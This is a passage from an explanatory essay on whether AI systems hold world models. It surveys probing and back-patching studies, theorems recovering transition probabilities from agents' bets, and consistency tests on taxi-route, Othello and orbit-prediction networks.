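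They tested this by back-patching, which means copying an internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and running the rest of the computation again. The model then gets a second chance to use the same information, with its weights and prompt unchanged. The table shows the average layer at which the intermediate answer first appeared, and the share of failures that back-patching at the word "Imagine", or its equivalent, could correct:

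| Model | Layer when the model succeeded | Layer when it failed | Failures corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

The corrections suggest that many of these failures came from where the information was in the network. There is weaker evidence that the failures happened because the intermediate answer appeared too late. In two models, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes, and one of these models, Pythia 6.9B, had the highest rate of correction. Delays at other stages may also matter, or the model may simply benefit from more computation.

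The correction rates are also generous, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. They present this as a measure of potential, not a practical method. It would help to know how often a state copied from an unrelated prompt produces the right answer by chance, although this is unlikely for an answer as specific as "Yoko Ono".

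Lepori and colleagues suggest that a similar intervention, making the layout available to earlier layers, might partly solve the problem in their own experiments. Letting the model write "John Lennon" first would have much the same effect, because the name would then pass through every layer again. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching if the only goal is correct answers.

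### Models that see more than they report

Vision-language models answer questions about images. A visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. Researchers can also test the encoder without the language model and compare its performance with that of the complete model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on six tasks that depend heavily on vision, such as finding which of four points in one image matches a marked point in another. The complete models did far worse than their encoders, and often no better than chance.

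When Fu and colleagues probed the visual information at every layer of the language model, they got about the same accuracy as from the encoder alone, which suggests that the information was not degraded as it passed through the layers. Tuning the prompt helped only somewhat. The models' choices also resembled the ones they made without seeing the image, which suggests that they were relying on habits about multiple-choice answers instead of the visual information. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the language model's ability to use what the encoder gave it.

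*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had encoded the relevant information when they answered a question wrongly. The questions covered about 6,000 photographs and asked for the colour, material or shape of an object, such as a traffic light. In these models the image comes before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the internal states for the image cannot contain hints from the question. The researchers trained probes to detect whether those states encoded both the object and its correct attribute. The probes found evidence of both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

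A probe can detect evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence. Let q be the share of errors in which the evidence is missing, and r the chance that the probe detects nothing in such a case. The probe then detects nothing in at least q × r of all errors, so q is at most the share in which it detected nothing, divided by r. To estimate r, they covered the object with noise and counted how often the probe detected nothing. For LLaVA, the probe detected nothing in 15.6% of errors, so the evidence was missing in at most 22.5%, and the model had encoded what it needed in at least 77.5%. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%. These bounds assume that the probe detects nothing at least as often when evidence is truly absent as when noise covers the object.

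*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a finding by Liao and colleagues that probes can overstate how much a model's states depend on the image unless researchers also test the probes with the image removed. Veikherman and colleagues' noise test largely addresses this concern. As they increased the noise on the object from none to 90%, the share of LLaVA's original errors in which the probe found evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%.

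They also tried to make the models use the evidence by increasing attention from the text to the part of the image containing the object. As expected, this corrected a larger share of the errors in which the probe had found evidence (25.2%) than of the others (12%). But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so either this was a crude way to make the models use the evidence or something else was also wrong.

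Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found a delay like the one in Biran and colleagues' study. Across three models and twelve benchmarks, the evidence for the right answer was readable from the middle layers but had little effect on the output until the last layers. When they swapped internal states between runs, only late states changed the answer. Colour and shape are much simpler than the layout of a grid, but they are facts about the situation in front of the model, and the errors show that a model can encode such facts and still report them wrongly.

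### A score near zero with the information missing

A system can also score low because it lacks the information it needs. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (October 2026), Strohm, Wagner and colleagues tested a planning system called LeWM on a new set of tasks, SLIM. The system controls a disc that can push small objects around a flat arena. An encoder compresses each image of the arena into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates how the list will change after each action. The planner tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and chooses those whose predicted outcome comes closest to an image of the goal.

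The system succeeded 98% of the time on an older task with one large block, but in 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM. The tasks were possible. A hand-written program that knew the true positions completed every trial at the first three levels of difficulty. At the fourth, it completed 28% of the trials, and all of them when given more time.

Strohm and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe to locate the disc from the encoder's output. Its average error was 163 pixels in an image 512 pixels wide, and always guessing the average position gave an error of 165. The researchers could not recover the objects' positions either. The predictor's forecasts were no more accurate than a copy of the current state, and the planner could barely distinguish good actions from bad ones. An evaluator who saw only the score might suspect the planner, the time limit or the goal images.

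The cause was the training. The system learns by predicting the next list of numbers, and SLIM's images change very little from one moment to the next. Random actions altered only 0.37% of the image at each step, compared with 0.64% in the older task, so an encoder could ignore the disc and the objects and still keep its prediction errors small.

Strohm and colleagues added a training objective that required the encoder's output to reveal which action had occurred between two images. The same kind of probe could then locate the disc to within 8.5 pixels, so its earlier failure was not just a weakness of the probe. Overall success rose from 0.3% to 35%. When the researchers shuffled the actions so that they no longer matched the images, the new objective had no benefit, which rules out the extra training as the explanation. The success rates by level were:

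| Level | Original system | With the added objective | Program that knows the positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy: move the disc | 0.7% | 99% | 100% |
| Medium: push straight | 0% | 24% | 100% |
| Hard: steer the push | 0.3% | 16% | 100% |
| Very hard: long diagonal push | 0% | 0% | 28% |

The repaired system still failed most of the pushing tasks, but for other reasons. When Strohm and colleagues gave its planner images of intermediate stages as well as the goal, one trained copy's success rate rose from 27% to 62% at the medium level and from 16% to 55% at the hard level. The world model was the same in both cases, so it had already been good enough for many of the tasks the system failed.

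At the very hard level, the original and repaired systems each failed all 300 trials, so their scores don't distinguish them. Better planning or more time might help the repaired system, but would do little for the original because its encoder had discarded the positions of the disc and the objects.

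## When does passing show that a world model is there?

At the hardest level of SLIM, a system with a usable world model and a system without one both scored zero. High scores can be just as hard to interpret. A language model that correctly answers that "cloud" lies two cells below "apple" on the nine-word grid may have only memorised the answer, if its training data contained that question and answer.

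New questions avoid this problem but may still have an easy answer. Suppose each question gives a starting word and two moves, such as "start on lamp, go right, then go left". If no move may leave the grid, there are 68 such questions, and in 24 of them the second move undoes the first. A system that always repeats the starting word therefore scores 35% without knowing anything about the layout. With ten moves, this shortcut still works 24% of the time. It never works with an odd number of moves, because they cannot lead back to the starting word. An evaluator who thinks of the shortcut can easily block it, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

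Longer walks do make memorising harder, because the number of possible questions grows quickly:

| Moves | Possible questions |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 10 | 278,528 |
| 20 | about 9 billion |
| 40 | about 10 quintillion |

### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that holds a conversation from memory. Its programmers store every sensible conversation that two people could type within, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's. Block argued that the machine is still not intelligent, because it only searches stored conversations, and that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

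Logically, no test of limited length can prove that a system works out its answers, because a system that looks them up in a list could also pass. But a list of answers to all the forty-move questions would fill nearly four million terabytes, since recording which of nine words is correct takes about 3.2 bits per question. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Even if the weights held nothing else, they could store the answer to only about one question in 240 million. If a model of that size scores well on a random sample of forty-move questions, it isn't looking up the answers in a list.

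Such a model must have a much more compact way to get the answers. It could use the layout and a rule for moving, but it might instead use a large collection of small rules like those in Othello-GPT. A pass is therefore good evidence of a world model only if the questions are too varied to answer from memory or with any simpler rule. Having many questions does not guarantee variety. Given a million rewordings of the two-move questions, the system could still score 35% by repeating the starting word. Varied questions keep down g, the chance of passing without a world model.

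An evaluator can estimate g only for the shortcuts they think of. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that any method that succeeds at a certain range of goals must contain the information in a world model.

### The agents and the goals

The proof concerns an agent in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, p(s′ | s, a). Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a limited error.

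The simplest goals require the agent to reach a particular state or take a particular action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal puts several of these simple goals in order. A goal can also be met in any of several alternative ways. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to judge which is more likely to work. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest alternative.

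For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. Because the agent is compared with the best possible one, bad luck in an unpredictable environment does not count against it.

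### Reading a probability from an agent's bets

Suppose the counter on the grid is unreliable. When the agent commands it to go right from "lamp", the counter moves to "horse" with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays at "lamp". The agent must give this command ten times, returning the counter to "lamp" when necessary. Before starting, the agent must bet on how many of the ten moves will succeed. It can bet on "at most k", perhaps by going up first, or on "more than k" by going left first. There is no time limit and the agent can always get back to "lamp", so its chance of winning depends only on the bet and the 0.7 probability.

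| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" | Better bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

An optimal agent switches to "at most k" at k = 7. Someone who did not know the probability could estimate it as 7/10, or 0.7. This estimate is approximate, because an optimal agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow that range. The researcher needs only the agent's first action for each value of k, so the agent does not have to make all ten attempts.

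A less capable agent's bets give a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the worse bet as long as its chance of winning is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at k = 6, because 35% is more than half of 65%, or wait until k = 8. At k = 5 and k = 8 it must choose the better bet, because the worse one has a 15% chance and the better one 85%. Its bets therefore give an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

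By asking for bets on every combination of state, action and next state, a researcher can recover all the transition probabilities. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues limits the error of each estimate p̂ of a true probability p:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Take p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51. The top of the fraction is 0.5 and the bottom is 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the error is at most √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105. A depth of 51 allows 25 attempts, because each attempt takes two steps (giving the command and getting the stated result) and the bet takes one. For other depths and failure rates, still with p = 0.5, the limits are:

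| Depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must contain fairly accurate probabilities if it reaches that rate on every goal up to depth 501. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With p = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error could be 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

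Below this bound, the paper gives a rule for small δ and large n, under which the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. The displayed bound shrinks only as 1/√n, even when δ is zero, but the appendix confirms that both are correct. The displayed bound comes from a general inequality that holds for every δ and n but is often loose. The faster rule approximates the number of successes by a bell curve, which is accurate only when there are many attempts. At depth 501, with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the appendix's formula limits the error to about 0.014, compared with 0.033 from the displayed bound. In the appendix, n is the number of attempts, about half the depth, but this does not change how the error scales.

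### Why one-step goals are not enough

The proof requires goals that take several steps. Suppose the agent only has to get from "lamp" to "horse" in a single move. The best command may be "right" whether it works 90% or 20% of the time, as long as no other command works more often. Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues shows that, in general, even if an agent is optimal at every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, we can't use its choices to bound any transition probability.

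An agent can choose optimally for one-step goals without its choices revealing how likely any transition is. The proof uses worlds in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal for a one-step goal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any transition probability from 0 to 1. The theorem applies to systems that only choose actions. A language model that gives a probability for each possible next word can reveal much more in one step.

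An older result, the good regulator theorem, has a similar weakness. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator which keeps its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to actions as a model, and people often cite the theorem as proof that successful control requires a world model. But the mapping could assign the same action to every state, so a wedge that holds a door open in any wind would count as having a model of the wind.

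*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this weakness to goal depth. A constant response can be enough for immediate control, but it fails when the task requires coordinating several steps.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' bets alone. The average errors were:

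| Training steps | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals improved the estimates at first but made little difference beyond a depth of 50, presumably because the estimates could not be much better than what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents with the most training, which suggests that a low average failure rate may be enough for it to work in practice.

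But the errors should be compared with the error from always guessing zero. Each action's probabilities add up to 1 over the 20 states, so this guess would have an average error of 0.05 if the average includes impossible transitions. In that case, only the better-trained agents did better than the guess. The researchers also built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model that is already there, but not whether agents built in other ways acquire one.

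### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can always see the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. If the agent can choose at random, δ must be below one half, since an agent that knows nothing can toss a coin to choose its bet and still do at least half as well as the best agent. The guarantee is also weaker. With 25 attempts, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's formula limits the error to about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that does not choose at random.

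The result extends to hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states, and an agent that wanders at random will eventually give the required command in the right place as many times as necessary, though it may never know that it has won. It only needs to know which bet is better, which requires knowing the transition probability. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

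Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle hidden states differently, by assuming that the researcher can reset the environment and so put the agent in the same situation repeatedly. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. The resets can be approximate, which adds a small, limited error. For most tests, a model of observations is a more natural kind of world model, because it concerns what the agent can see.

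Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. In the unreliable grid, the agent could bet on either one failed move or several successful moves in a row. The chance of one failure is 30%, compared with 34% for three successes in a row and 24% for four, so an optimal agent chooses three successes over the failure but the failure over four successes. These choices imply that the probability of a successful move is between 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the ten-attempt bets gave. The bets are simpler because each goal has only two alternatives, whereas "at most 7 of 10" covers every order in which the successes could occur.

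### Agents that cope with changes to the world

The theorem about bets varies the goal and keeps the world fixed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead considers an agent with a single goal that must keep making good decisions when its environment changes. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

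The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor should flag a patient as infected whenever the chance of infection is above 20%, and we want to know what the doctor thinks the usual infection rate is. We tell the doctor that, with probability q, an accident has infected everyone on the ward, and that otherwise nothing has changed. If the usual rate is r, the chance of infection is q + (1 − q)r. A doctor who starts flagging patients when q passes 0.1 must think that 0.1 + 0.9r = 0.2, which makes r about 11%.

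Richens and Everitt can combine many such changes to recover the causes and probabilities of everything that affects how well the agent's decisions turn out. This works for almost all environments of the kind they consider. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in what they recover grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causes may be undetectable.

The proof applies only if the agent can cope with a very wide range of changes and its decision doesn't affect the environment. The second condition rules out most games and navigation. The proof also assumes that the agent is told what has changed. The forum post *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that real agents have to work this out through their senses. One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply, but pointed out that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder, so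 an agent that can do it must also have learned the causal model.

Richens and colleagues argue that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed world than to pursue new goals in the same one. An agent might plan well by knowing that a falling barometer and an approaching storm go together, without knowing which causes which. Its plans would fail only if someone moved the needle by hand.

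### What the agent has to contain

These theorems do not exclude Block's machine. Such a machine could store the optimal first action for every bet in the unreliable grid, with entries such as "more than 6" and "at most 7". A researcher who applied the proof to these entries would recover the probability 0.7. But the machine never uses that number when it answers. It looks up one entry and prints it, without combining the information spread across the whole list.

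Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, encodes a world model, not that the agent uses this model to plan. Because a system's weights determine its policy, the theorem shows that the information is encoded in the sense defined earlier. The system may still lack a separate representation of the environment that a probe could read or an edit could change.

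*An Illustrated Summary* makes the same objection to the title of the 2024 paper. According to the post, a claim about a world model is about how a mind works inside, whereas the theorem describes only what someone could reconstruct from the agent's decisions. The reconstruction also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. In the post's example, researchers question a person or a language model about health. One might ask about sodium, blood pressure and inflammation, and another about diet and life expectancy. Each would recover a different set of causal beliefs, and neither set would necessarily match the concepts that the person or model reasons with.

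I think the objection is right about mechanisms but only slightly weakens the theorems as evidence against simple shortcuts. An agent that meets the conditions must have the right information about every transition the conditions cover, however it stores that information. In all but small environments, a full list of answers would also be impractically long, as with the forty-move questions.

### What a benchmark can establish

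The theorem requires the agent to meet the failure rate on every goal in the required set, but a benchmark tests only a sample. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Ten attempts allow 11 values of k for each combination, which makes 22,000 bets. If an agent does well on 1,000 bets chosen at random, we can be about 95% confident that it would fail no more than 0.3% of all 22,000. But 0.3% is 66 bets, which could include every bet on six of the transitions. The agent might know nothing about those six, and complete failure on a single bet would raise δ to 1.

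Nayebi's result suits a benchmark better because it needs only a low average failure rate over bets drawn at random, and it allows the agent to choose at random. The limit on the average error depends on a constant that the researcher can choose. With one convenient choice, it is roughly

2/√n + 1.33 × (average failure rate),

where n is the number of attempts, plus a small term that shrinks as 1/n. With 1,000 attempts and an average failure rate of 5%, the average error is at most about 0.13. Half of that comes from the failure rate and would remain however many attempts the goals involved. The guarantee covers the average over all the transitions, so six unknown ones would barely affect it.

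The benchmark would also have to consist of these bets, or of other goals that depend on every transition in question. Nayebi notes that no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions its goals never test. On the nine-word grid, twelve links join neighbouring cells, and a ten-move walk can cross at most ten of them. If none of the test's walks crosses the link between "glove" and "piano", a perfect score is no evidence that the system knows about that link.

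Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any realistic agent stays within a single failure rate on every goal. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions using only the current state and the goal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse than δ allows. Small weaknesses can add up over a long goal, as rare slips would in a long Tower of Hanoi solution.

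They therefore give a guarantee for one transition at a time. The agent bets on whether exactly r or exactly r + 1 of its attempts will succeed, and if it meets the failure rate on these bets, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

With 25 attempts, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.055, roughly half the limit from Theorem 1. The second term does not shrink as the number of attempts grows, so for very deep goals Theorem 1 gives the tighter limit.

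The procedure decides whether a transition qualifies by comparing the agent's bets with the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it cannot be used to discover how an unknown environment works. This limit matters little when an evaluator wants to know whether a system has learned a particular grid or maze, because the evaluator usually knows the true probabilities already.

In one demonstration, Lu and colleagues built an agent that planned with a model learned from limited experience of a 625-cell maze. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent reliably collected the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had not passed, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

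They prove that when an agent falls short on a goal, its behaviour also fits a false model. Suppose an agent keeps pulling a lever that rarely works, although a better lever is available. It would do well in a world where that lever worked most of the time, so someone who assumed that the agent was competent would infer the wrong probabilities from its choices. Lu and colleagues make no claim about the transitions that fail their check, because they cannot tell whether bad planning or a wrong model is responsible.

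## Can any behavioural test show that a world model is missing?

Despite this difficulty, other researchers have used behavioural tests to argue that a system has an incoherent model of its environment, or none at all. The best of these tests check whether a system's outputs contradict each other, since a system that always followed one model would not contradict itself.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

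Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi rides in New York. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network was trained on shortest routes, another on random walks, and a third on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. The networks then planned routes between intersections that were not paired in training. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were possible, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

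Nearly every next turn that the networks predicted was legal, but this is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping a record of the board. Two positions can also allow the same next moves and differ only in what is possible much later.

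The researchers therefore looked at longer continuations, using a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the 1950s. It implies that two situations differ only if some sequence of moves is possible from one and not from the other. This gave them two tests:

- *Compression.* Two routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. Any continuation that the network accepts after one route, it should accept after the other.
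- *Distinction.* Two routes lead to different situations. The network should accept the continuations that are possible from only one of them in that situation alone.

A network accepts a continuation if it gives every direction in the continuation a probability above 1%. On the nine-word grid, "right, down" and "down, right" both take the counter from "lamp" to "piano". A network that accepts "up, up" after the first route but not after the second fails the compression test.

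The distinction test has two scores. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of those the network treats that way that really are. Vafa and colleagues also trained a linear probe to read the current intersection from each network's internal states:

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
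| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

To see what map the outputs implied, Vafa and colleagues wrote a program that fitted streets to 6,400 routes from each network. The program kept the real intersections, used real streets where it could, and added a new street only when a route contained a direction that no real street allowed. Even the map for the network trained on random walks contained impossible streets. One was labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed bridges to pass over their neighbours. About a fifth of that network's routes contained an error, but when the researchers put random errors into the same share of correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

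They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as if a driver had met a detour. The share of routes that still reached the destination legally was:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

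In these tests, the networks' outputs did not follow one coherent street map. The two networks trained on shortest routes planned routes well, but their planning can collapse after a small disturbance. These results do not rule out that the networks had encoded an accurate map.

Part of the reason is what the networks had learned to do. A network with a perfect map that had learned to give only shortest routes would assign very little probability to legal but roundabout turns, so it would reject many possible continuations and score badly on recall. The networks had also never seen a route that went off course, so a detour gave them an unfamiliar kind of input as well as a new planning problem.

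The network trained on random walks avoids both difficulties, so its 50% score on compression is harder to dismiss. But the scoring was strict. The researchers sampled thirty continuations for each pair of routes and failed the pair if they found a single mismatch. If the continuations averaged forty turns, one mismatch in about 1,700 turns would produce a score of 50%. The same network handled detours at half of all turns.

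The impossible streets in the reconstructed map may partly reflect a network that lost track of its position. A driver with a perfect map who thinks she is a block further east than she is will give directions that no street allows, and the program would turn those directions into impossible streets. The random errors in the control were different, because each corrupted route changed a direction and then carried on from the right place.

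A network can pass these tests. Vafa and colleagues applied them to a version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, and it scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on both measures of distinction. Other researchers had already found and edited this network's internal representation of the board. A version trained on championship games scored 0% on compression. One network's success is useful evidence, but we cannot infer from it how often a network with a world model would fail.

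Language models raise a further problem because their answers vary for many reasons. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 21% on compression, a test of whether it gave the same verdicts on new statements after two equivalent sets of clues. Each trial compared five pairs of verdicts and counted as a failure if any pair disagreed. A system that misjudged 16% of statements at random would also score about 21%. This is good evidence that GPT-4's verdicts were unreliable, but much weaker evidence that it could not represent three people in three seats.

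### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network learns from a little new data. They reasoned that any learner has to guess beyond its examples, and that a learner with a model of the situation should guess in line with that model. For example, someone who understands gravity needs only a few measurements to work out the force on a planet everywhere in its orbit.

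The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained copies of it on small datasets whose answers depended on the masses, relative positions and velocities in each system. When extrapolating, the copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

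In another experiment, the new task was to predict the force of gravity. Newton's law makes it proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After the network was trained further on thousands of systems, a program searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, that formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program found a different formula for each of the five samples, and none was correct.

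As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, along with the same force data. The formula program recovered Newton's law from this learner's predictions all five times, so the failures were not due to a shortage of data or a weakness in the formula program. But because the learner was given the physical state directly, the control does not show how well a network would do if it had encoded the state somewhere among thousands of other numbers and had to use it on a new task.

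Their results on Othello suggest that such a network might do badly. They assigned random yes-or-no labels to board positions, trained a network on 100 labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned to play legal moves scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The transformer that had learned legal moves did worse at giving different boards different labels, scoring 0.62 against 0.84 for the untrained one. But when the task was to say which colour had more discs and there was plenty of training data, it reached 96% and the untrained one 75%. It evidently had information that helped with a question about the whole board, but the random-label test did not reveal it.

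Vafa and colleagues suggest that their networks group together boards that allow the same legal moves. A network trained further to draw the board often got discs wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. Such a grouping would be a coarser model than the full board, suited to the network's original task.

### A reply to the orbit study

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the orbit network to find out why it failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. The tokens start with random internal representations, so the network has to learn from data that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear probe on the token representations recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, where 1 would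 be perfect. Over the range the tokens covered, this corresponds to a typical error of about eleven times the Earth's distance from the sun.

They argue that a network that represented distance so poorly could not have computed a force that depends on it. The evidence supports the conclusion that the network lacked a Newtonian model, but the probe tested only for a linear encoding in the tokens' initial representations. The network predicted positions far more accurately than the probe could recover them, so it must also have distinguished positions in some other way.

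Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on simpler data, one planet at a time, using continuous coordinates instead of tokens. They added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With only the last two positions, a linear probe could recover the gravitational force with an R² of 0.999. With a hundred positions, this fell to about 0.9, but the probe could now recover the size and shape of the planet's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The network given a hundred positions had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits instead of Newton's explanation of them, and it predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately than the network that encoded the forces.

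Under the broad definition, the Keplerian network has a world model, because the ellipse describes how the planet moves. It would probably fail a test for Newton's law, though, and the evaluator might conclude that it had no world model. A negative result is evidence only against the particular model being tested for. The network that encoded forces would also make a good control for the original experiment. If it extrapolated as Newton's laws require after further training on a small dataset, the original network's failure would be stronger evidence that it lacked a Newtonian model.

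In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tried a version of the force experiment on three 2025 language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). In each prompt, they gave 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the rest. They did not mention that the outcomes were the gravitational force. Most of the predictions were poor.

The task needs only one fact about physics, which is that force times squared distance is constant within each system because the masses stay the same. Two of the examples in the published prompt give about 0.0212 for this constant, and dividing it by the squared distance at any other point gives the missing force. These models can all reproduce Newton's law, so no one would conclude from their failure that they had never learned it. They may not have recognised that the law applied. Repeating the test with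 the word "force" in the prompt would help settle whether they did.

### Failures that persist across formats

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models lack world models, citing the range of their failures. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight in chess, then made that move in a game. The reasoning model o3 also made illegal moves. Grok 3 played noughts and crosses with the letters y and z, and failed to recognise when its opponent completed a row. ChatGPT also drew a dog with five legs and called the American actor Harry Shearer British. The form of the argument does not depend on these particular models, which newer ones have long since replaced.

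The strongest argument that a world model is missing is an inference to the best explanation. If a system keeps failing when the format of the task changes, anyone who maintains that it has a world model needs more and more separate explanations, whereas a missing world model would explain all the failures.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the formats share an obstacle. Let c be the chance that something other than a missing world model blocks the system in every format the evaluator tries. If the probability that the system has a world model starts at 50%, it approaches c/(1 + c) after failures in enough formats. That is 17% if c is 0.2, and 5% if c is 0.05. This is the same floor as before, with c in place of 1 − u. Adding formats helps only if the new ones avoid an obstacle that the old ones share.

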